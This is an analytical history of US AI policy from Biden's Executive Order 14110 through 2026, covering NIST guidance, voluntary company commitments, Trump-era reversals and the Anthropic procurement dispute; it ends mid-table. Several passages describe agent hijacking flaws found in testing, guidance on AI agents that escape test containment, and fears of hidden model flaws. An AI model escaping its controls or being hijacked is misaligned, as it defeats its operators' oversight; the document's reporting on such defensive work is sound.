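On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order instructed federal agencies. The part that bound AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This part directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

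The companies had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, and who held the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs). They also had to describe how they protected the weights and report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own criteria, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

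A White House spokesperson said the mandate would be enforceable, according to *The AI Executive Order* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But it only required companies to report, and the order gave officials no power to block a release. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that when the administration began to apply the mandate in January 2024, companies had to disclose the relevant red-teaming they had done, but their tests did not yet have to meet a common standard.

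The order would have closed that gap by linking the reports to guidance. Once NIST had written red-teaming guidelines, companies would have had to report their models' results in tests based on them, so a voluntary document would have helped define a legal duty. NIST was still taking comments on its main guidelines for these models when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also set out a slower route to binding rules for critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into its safety guidelines for operators, and agencies were then to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

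### Guidance on generative AI and misuse

The order gave NIST 270 days to produce its guidance. On 26 July 2024, the last day, NIST issued three finished documents and one draft, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), applied the AI RMF to models that generate text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, ranging from false statements and invasions of privacy to help with weapons. It suggests more than two hundred actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

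NIST suggested that developers set minimum standards a model must meet before release, and that they plan tests for weapons and hacking capabilities before they develop a highly capable model. It also suggested that they have a plan to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable, and that they protect whistleblowers. But the developer still decides what risk is unacceptable. NIST also limited the profile to risks it already had evidence for, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This made the profile easier to defend in 2024, but less useful to a company preparing a model more capable than any that existed.

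*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, deals with deliberate misuse. The institute, a NIST body that later became CAISI, published this second version in January 2025. The draft is aimed mainly at the company that first develops a model. Its seven objectives, which follow the model's life cycle, are to identify how people might misuse the model, plan for that misuse, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what the developer has done. Throughout, the draft focuses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what criminals can already do with other tools.

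The institute openly acknowledged that a model that fails a test that uses few resources may be harmless under realistic conditions, that few methods existed for checking whether safeguards work, and that many safeguards failed when a user merely reworded a request. The software trade association SIIA had asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Another industry group, The AI Alliance, said that NIST had adopted many of the group's recommendations in the second draft.

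This influence makes the effect of guidance harder to judge. When NIST builds companies' advice and existing methods into its documents, those companies will appear to comply without changing anything. A match between a leading company's conduct and NIST's text is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the conduct. The guidance may still affect developers that had no such methods.

### Early access to new models

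The Safety Institute had more direct contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 29 August 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would study the models' capabilities and risks with the companies. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

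Under these terms, officials could find a dangerous capability before the public could use the model, but the announcement mentions no right to delay a release and no duty on the companies to act on the suggestions. The companies' motives for signing are uncertain. NIST linked the agreements to Biden's order and to earlier pledges. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. A company hoping to avoid legislation has good reason to show that voluntary testing works, and the companies may also have wanted the government's expertise on weapons, much of which is secret.

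### The White House commitments

The pledges NIST mentioned dated from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released, while the September version covered models more powerful than any the company itself had produced.

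The document was three pages long and created no system for checking whether companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the pledge's wording, and searching each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers did not find enough evidence. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

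| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models internally and with outside experts, including for weapons and hacking risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 17% (23% in the detailed scores) |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
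| Provenance | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Support safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Society's challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | 35% |

The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple was last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the search ended. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator, worth 3.3 percentage points.

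Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (76 per cent). This is only moderate agreement, because roughly half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to the pledge's vague wording. For instance, the pledge did not say how much a company must do to "protect children".

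Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper's headline figures, an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero, count Palantir as zero. Its detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave 10 companies at zero. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that showed they were keeping this promise.

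Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements of August 2024. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming demonstrably covered all the risks listed in the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market the models.

### How far public evidence can be trusted

A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer might have an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees and keep it secret so that those employees cannot evade it. It may also lack permission to reveal what it has told a government or another company. The researchers used no leaks, press reports or outside analyses, and they acknowledged that companies often remove documents or bury them in their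 websites. The scores for security and information sharing therefore probably understate what companies did.

Other scores are probably too high. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for provenance because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Companies also received credit for any constructive step, even if their other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

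Companies' own claims were even less reliable. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues did not count this public material as information sharing, though Meta earned points on that commitment in other ways. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting software flaws, but did not say that it covered AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave it no point for third-party reporting. They recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report it. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken.

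Secrecy also weakens the pressure to comply. A company that breaks a pledge risks bad publicity only if somebody notices, and outsiders can't tell that a company lacks an insider-threat programme if the companies that have one also say nothing about it.

### Whether the pledges changed conduct

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. These differences do not by themselves show that signing early or joining the Forum made companies behave better.

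But these are nearly the same comparison, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, well below the average of the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early was enough. A more likely explanation is that the companies that signed first already tested their models and published the results, or had the staff and money to start. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence before the search ended.

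The study also did not score the companies as they were in June 2023, before the pledge, and it included no developers that never signed. A researcher would need both to estimate the pledge's effect. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 40 to 53 per cent. If the scores of similar companies that had not signed rose from 30 to 43, the pledge would have had no visible effect. If those companies had stayed at 30, the pledge would deserve some credit, although the signatories might have joined because they were already planning to improve.

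The evidence of influence is strongest for published safety policies, and it comes from a different pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework. Each company was to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. The Forum then published technical reports on how to put such frameworks into practice. Outsiders could check the promise to publish, unlike the promise to "protect children". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. The pledge may have prompted some of the other twelve to publish, but the count does not show how many would have done so anyway.

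The August 2024 memoranda are the clearest example of a change in testing. They gave the government formal access to two companies' models before release, and the researchers found no equivalent agreement with any of the other fourteen signatories. The change came about because the two companies consented to it, and no general framework or pledge had secured the same consent from the others.

There is no comparable evidence about release decisions. The 30 indicators cover whether companies tested their models and reported the results, but none covers whether a company delayed, altered or cancelled a release because of what it found. The reports that Biden's order required might have helped show this, but they went to the government, not the public.

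## 2025: what a new administration removed, rewrote and left in place

Donald Trump ended Biden's reporting mandate by revoking Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, and he signed Executive Order 14179 three days later, as the law firm Lathrop GPM recounts. The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required the companies to report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule by January, so the new administration had no such rule to repeal.

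### The reversals

Most other AI guidance from the Biden years lasted a few weeks or months longer, and some of it is still posted. The table counts days up to 5 December 2026 for documents that nobody has withdrawn.

| Document | Issuer | Issued | Withdrawn or replaced | Days in force | Method of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 | New executive order |
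| Guidance on hiring software and disability | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | 12 May 2022 | About 27 January 2025 | About 990 | Deletion from the website |
| Guidance on hiring software and race or sex discrimination | EEOC | 18 May 2023 | About 27 January 2025 | About 620 | Deletion from the website |
| Memo M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI | White House budget office | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 371 | Replacement memo, M-25-21 |
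| Circular 2024-06 on algorithmic scores for workers | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 24 October 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 200 | One notice withdrawing 67 documents |
| The AI Safety Institute's name and mission | Commerce Department | 1 November 2023 | 3 June 2025 | 580 | Announcement by the commerce secretary |
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | 26 January 2023 | White House ordered a revision on 23 July 2025 | 1,409 so far | None yet |
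| Generative AI Profile | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Still posted | 862 so far | None |

The EEOC, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, took down its AI guidance, including a 2023 document that explained how an old rule of thumb applies to software that screens job applicants. Under that rule, it is a warning sign of unlawful discrimination if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a program passes 60 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, which is below that threshold. Deleting the explanation changed neither the Civil Rights Act nor the 1978 guidelines that contain the rule. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give cases based on such disparities the lowest priority, which lowered an employer's chance of facing a federal investigation. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California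 let older job applicants pursue a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers.

The consumer-finance bureau acted more formally, withdrawing 67 documents in a single notice. One was its circular warning employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when they buy background reports or algorithmic scores on their workers, so they need the worker's consent and must give notice before acting on a bad score. The bureau said that from then on it would issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance.

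The budget office's memos bind federal agencies and affect companies only through what the agencies buy. M-24-10 had separate lists of duties for AI that could affect people's safety and AI that could affect their rights. M-25-21, the most thorough rewriting of 2025, merged the two into "high-impact AI" and kept most of the procedure, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. It removed the parts that the new administration objected to politically, which were the duty to look for and reduce discrimination by algorithms and the option for people to refuse an automated decision. It also gave agencies another year to comply, although the first memo's deadline had passed in December 2024.

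### Withdrawing guidance and repealing a rule

An agency can drop guidance this quickly because, under *Perez*, it can change an interpretation by the same procedure it used to issue it, which may be none. A president can revoke an executive order even more easily because the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so courts cannot review the revocation under that act.

A legislative rule is much harder to remove. The agency has to publish a proposal to repeal it, take comments and give reasons that will survive in court. The Supreme Court set the standard for those reasons in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration reopened the question in February 1981 and rescinded the requirement in October, arguing that most carmakers would choose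 belts that drivers could easily detach. The justices agreed that this might be a problem with the belts, but faulted the department for never considering a requirement for airbags alone. They held that a repeal needs the same reasoned explanation as a new rule. The department had to start again and issued a new requirement in July 1984.

The standard lets a new administration change policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), broadcasters challenged the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat even a single swear word on air as indecent, after years of tolerating isolated ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the commission, five to four. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously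 relied on the old policy.

Three repeals by the first Trump administration show how much longer it can take to remove a regulation. The FCC took 265 days from publishing its proposal to publishing the repeal of its net-neutrality rules. The EPA took 630 days to repeal the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power stations, and the EPA and the Army took 817 to repeal a rule on which waters the Clean Water Act covers. Measured from Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the three repeals took 398, 899 and 1,005 days, an average of 767. By the same measure, the 2025 administration removed Biden's AI order on the day of the inauguration, the EEOC's pages after about 7 days, M-24-10 after 73 and the consumer-finance circular after 112, an average of 48 days, or about two years less.

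That estimate comes from a few cases involving some of the most contested regulations of their time, so a minor rule might go faster. But the estimate leaves out litigation. The D.C. Circuit threw out the power-plant repeal on 19 January 2021, the day before Trump left office, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling only in 2022. For an AI developer, a two-year delay could span several generations of models.

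The contrast also has exceptions. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, an earlier deferral programme on which the Obama administration had modelled DAPA. Almost three years later, the Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The government had created DACA by memo, but about 700,000 people held work permits through it, and the department had not considered how they relied on the programme. No comparable benefit depended on the AI guidance in the table. Conversely, an agency can refuse to enforce a regulation that is still on the books, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. And in April 2025 Trump told agencies to skip notice and comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful, using the APA's "good cause" exception. If a court rejects an agency's use of the exception,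 the rule returns.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

No statute established Biden's AI Safety Institute, so the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could remake it by announcement. In June 2025 he turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST" and become industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

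The new name signalled a change in purpose. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Wired had already reported in March 2025 that the institute's new terms for its outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and prioritised reducing "ideological bias". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists CAISI's duties, which focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' systems and represents the United States abroad against foreign rules it considers burdensome.

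Yet the work that mattered most to frontier developers hardly changed. The research-policy organisation SSTI reported that the centre was still to write voluntary guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. Weapons and hacking had already been central to the institute's draft on misuse. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, welcomed the new focus and said the remaining challenge was to give CAISI enough money and authority. His group also pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI had started in Trump's first term, which may have made it easier to keep.

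On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and by mid-October CAISI had been renamed again, as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now. Agencies have applied the order unevenly. Some still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

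### The unfinished revision of the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST has not finished the revision. In August 2026, its *AI RMF 1.0* page still carried the original 2023 text, below a note that acknowledged the instruction and described a new version as in progress. NIST's list of AI news up to 5 December 2026, 500 days after the instruction, includes no revised framework.

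NIST has given no reason for the delay. One possibility is that the references due for removal are part of the framework's structure. One of its categories of outcomes is that organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their teams. The framework also includes fairness in its definition of a trustworthy system, and its opening paragraph lists the environment among the things AI can harm. The named words would be easy to delete, but the Action Plan does not settle substantive questions such as whether a lender should still test a credit model for harmful bias.

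NIST also drafted the original framework in long consultation with companies and other outside groups, and still calls it a "consensus resource" on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. If NIST cut the text without consulting them, companies would have less reason to treat the next version as their own. The president also could not abolish the framework as he abolished Biden's order, because the statute behind it requires NIST to update it periodically. The administration can change its contents but would need Congress to end that duty.

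The 2023 text therefore remains the only complete version available to companies. A bank or software firm that built its procedures around it in 2023 has had nothing new to adopt. NIST has begun to extend the text, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile applying the framework to critical infrastructure. The new profile will only suggest practices for operators to consider, whereas the infrastructure guidelines planned under Biden's order were a step towards mandatory rules.

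### What companies kept

The voluntary commitments that companies made in 2023 stayed in place after the administration that negotiated them left office. A president cannot revoke a company's promise, and the regulations meant to replace these promises have never come into force. But nobody in the new White House had a reason to ask about the commitments.

Around the end of February 2025, Anthropic removed the commitments from its online transparency pages. A watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed the change, and TechCrunch reported it. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them, which is consistent with the page that Wang and colleagues later praised. No official had asked Anthropic to restore the commitments. A small outside group kept them in public view, which it could do only because Anthropic had published them.

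Testing agreements held up better. In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two new security flaws that let an attacker take control about half the time when combined with a trick for hijacking the agent. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed them within one business day. The company got free testing by people with government expertise, and the government got a look at new models. That exchange did not depend on Biden's order, so both sides had reason to continue it after the order was revoked.

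Companies also kept using NIST's vocabulary. Microsoft's responsible-AI report of June 2025 still described its work as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, the four functions of the AI RMF. This is weak evidence that the framework influenced models, since a company can rename what it already does. Such habits may last because, once a firm has written its templates, trained its staff and told its customers that it follows the framework, changing the vocabulary costs money and brings no benefit. The compliance officers whom Parrillo described also have little reason to abandon a working procedure just because a new administration has taken office.

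More burdensome promises have been less secure. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back models unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. Among its reasons were competition and a federal policy climate that had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Neither promise came from a document that Trump withdrew, and both companies faced fast-moving rivals under either president, so these cases can't show that the withdrawal of guidance caused the retreat. But Anthropic did treat the government's lack of interest as relevant to what it could do alone.

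### New guidance from NIST and CAISI

New work soon filled the gap left by the withdrawals. NIST's list of the centre's work shows steady output from the second half of 2025, much of it about measurement. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators of language models should state the statistical model behind their results. If a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, its score is a nearly exact measure of its performance on those questions. As a prediction of performance on similar questions, the score has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, because of luck in which questions were chosen. NIST AI 800-4 collects the difficulties practitioners have in monitoring AI systems after release.

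The centre's published assessments have focused on Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and, in 2026, two from Z.ai. Its January 2025 draft on misuse is the nearest thing to federal safety guidance for frontier developers. The list includes this second draft but no final version.

Security has been the other main theme. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems and to using AI in cyber defence, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data that only the programme holds. Keeping the data private prevents developers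 from training their models on the test.

On 16 October 2026, the centre at NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It recommends ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The definition excludes cases where a criminal has hijacked the agent, because someone directed its actions.

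The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. A developer should put technical controls in place before a test, watch for unexpected activity and secure the monitoring itself. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, staff should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down and check that the containment works before letting the agent resume. They should then coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the practices the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

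In 2024 NIST left "speculative risks" from more advanced systems out of its generative AI profile. Two years later, under an administration that had dropped the word "safety" from the centre's name, it was advising companies on what to do when an AI agent escapes its controls. By then there were reports of such incidents, and NIST could respond without waiting for Congress or a rulemaking. But it could not require companies to notify the government. The document itself creates no legal duty to follow the ninth practice, which a developer might ignore for fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit.

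Three more publications followed in November. On 2 November NIST reported on a workshop where more than 400 people had discussed AI incidents, as part of work prompted by the Action Plan. NIST expects to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and to consider new resources for model developers (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later it issued a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents and ways to resist them, and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

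On 24 November the centre issued a draft on evaluating "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. A study might give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a laboratory task. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 20 per cent without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. The draft develops the idea of marginal risk from the Safety Institute's unfinished misuse draft. The public has until 22 February 2027 to comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This ninety-day consultation is close to what Conrad wanted for important guidance, but NIST does not have to hold it or answer the comments in a way that a court could review.

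### The value and cost of easy reversal

Supporters of flexible guidance can point to the reporting threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ training operations, which was quickly becoming outdated. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. It had about 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each word fragment) and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. A standard estimate multiplies the two figures and then multiplies by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. The order did not cover DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but an American developer using similar methods could have stayed well below the threshold. The Commerce Department had the power to change the threshold, but if Congress had set it in a statute, only Congress could have changed it.

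Trump benefited from the same flexibility. In June 2026, less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, he signed an order that asks developers to share certain new models with the government before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes it as a notable change for an administration that had concentrated on removing rules. Trump made the change without a comment period and had no regulation to amend.

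Companies that invest in following guidance can lose money if it is withdrawn early. Suppose a developer could build a secure testing facility for $40 million and run it for $2 million a year. While government guidance favours such facilities, the developer gains goodwill and easier approvals worth $15 million a year, or $13 million after running costs. If the guidance lasts four years, the facility earns $52 million and is worth building. If it lasts only 448 days, as Executive Order 14110 did, the facility earns about $16 million. A developer that thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects to earn $34 million, which is less than the construction cost, so it does not build even though it has no objection to the guidance.

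Once the facility is built, the developer can't recover the $40 million, and it will keep the facility open if customers, insurers or its own engineers value it at more than $2 million a year. Documentation and testing agreements may have lasted through 2025 because they were already in place and cost little to continue. A new president's power to cancel guidance overnight does the most damage to safeguards that companies have not yet paid for, such as stronger protection for model weights.

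## 2025 and 2026: purchasing rules as a lever on what models say and permit

The White House can also influence AI models as a customer. It sends federal agencies a memo on what to buy, and the agencies write the memo's requirements into their contracts. A developer that wants the business accepts those requirements and is bound by them once the contract is signed. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contract matters from its notice-and-comment procedure.

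A federal contract that changes how a developer trains its model can also affect private users, because frontier models are expensive to train and the developer may prefer to sell everyone the same one. A developer can limit this effect by giving the government a separate model or a separate system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question). Since March 2025, for example, the Defense Department has used dedicated "Claude Gov" models from Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude instead, which in 2025 refused some staff prompts until Anthropic helped arrange suitable access.

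### Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04

On 23 July 2025, the day of the AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Among its examples was an image model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order tells agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles:

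- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

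The exception for judgments that users can find out about matters because a vendor can meet that part of the test by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could argue that it may keep a contested instruction if it shows the customer the instruction, although the order also requires models to be neutral. Contracts must include the principles, and a vendor that breaks them, fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time and loses the contract pays the cost of removing the model.

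The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance to agencies, and its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04 three weeks late, on 11 December. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires an agency buying a language model to request four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Depending on how it plans to use the model, the agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests, training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It should avoid demanding model weights where it can.

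Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending them. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply its requirements to them anyway. It expires after two years unless the budget office renews it. Vought advised agencies to label the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

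Neither document sets a passing score. Suppose a vendor gives its model 200 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for and against gun control, and finds that one side gets a noticeably better response in 20 pairs. The agency has to decide for itself whether 10 per cent is too many. It also relies on the vendor's own test. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised this reliance and the light scrutiny of existing contracts.

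It is hard to tell whether these rules changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of their models' political bias in autumn 2025, after the order and before the memo. The order may have prompted them, but both companies also want customers of every political persuasion, and publishing a test doesn't show that a developer altered its model. Under the memo, vendors give documents to agencies, but no one has to publish them, so a developer could rewrite a system prompt for a federal contract without outsiders knowing. Researchers could get better evidence by giving a model the same political test before and after its developer signed such a contract, then comparing the change with any change in models the government does not buy.

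### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The evidence is clearer that purchasing pressure changed a developer's terms for government use of its models. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

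On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting mandate, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The designation was an order with direct legal force, unlike a purchasing memo. It required no public rulemaking, and neither did the export-control letter Anthropic received in June.

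The government argued that a supplier should not control how the military uses a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that its restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". He said the company had proposed that officials call it for permission when they needed an exception, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or hide flaws in it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military could not tolerate the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

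Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its two restrictions had applied for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions technically or see how the military used Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

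Faced with this evidence, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly corrupt a future model. The department tests each new model before using it, but no test can cover every situation in which a hidden flaw might appear. Testing has the same limit for every other AI supplier's models, so the case for singling out Anthropic depended on distrust of the company.

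### Losing a contract and being punished for refusing one

If the department had only switched to another supplier, Anthropic would have lost its two-year agreement. The Supreme Court has long recognised the government's broad freedom to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic did not dispute that the department could stop using Claude. Hegseth's post went much further by restricting the department's other suppliers. Suppose a carmaker sells trucks to the Army and uses Claude to write advertisements for family cars. It could keep using Claude if the Army stopped buying it, but under the post it would have had to give up either Claude or its Army business.

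Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. In the formula for following guidance, a firm that turns down a contract normally loses only B, the value of that business. Here the government added a very large sanction, S, which it had announced in advance.

| Measure | Effect | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The department stops buying Claude | Lawful, unless done to punish speech |
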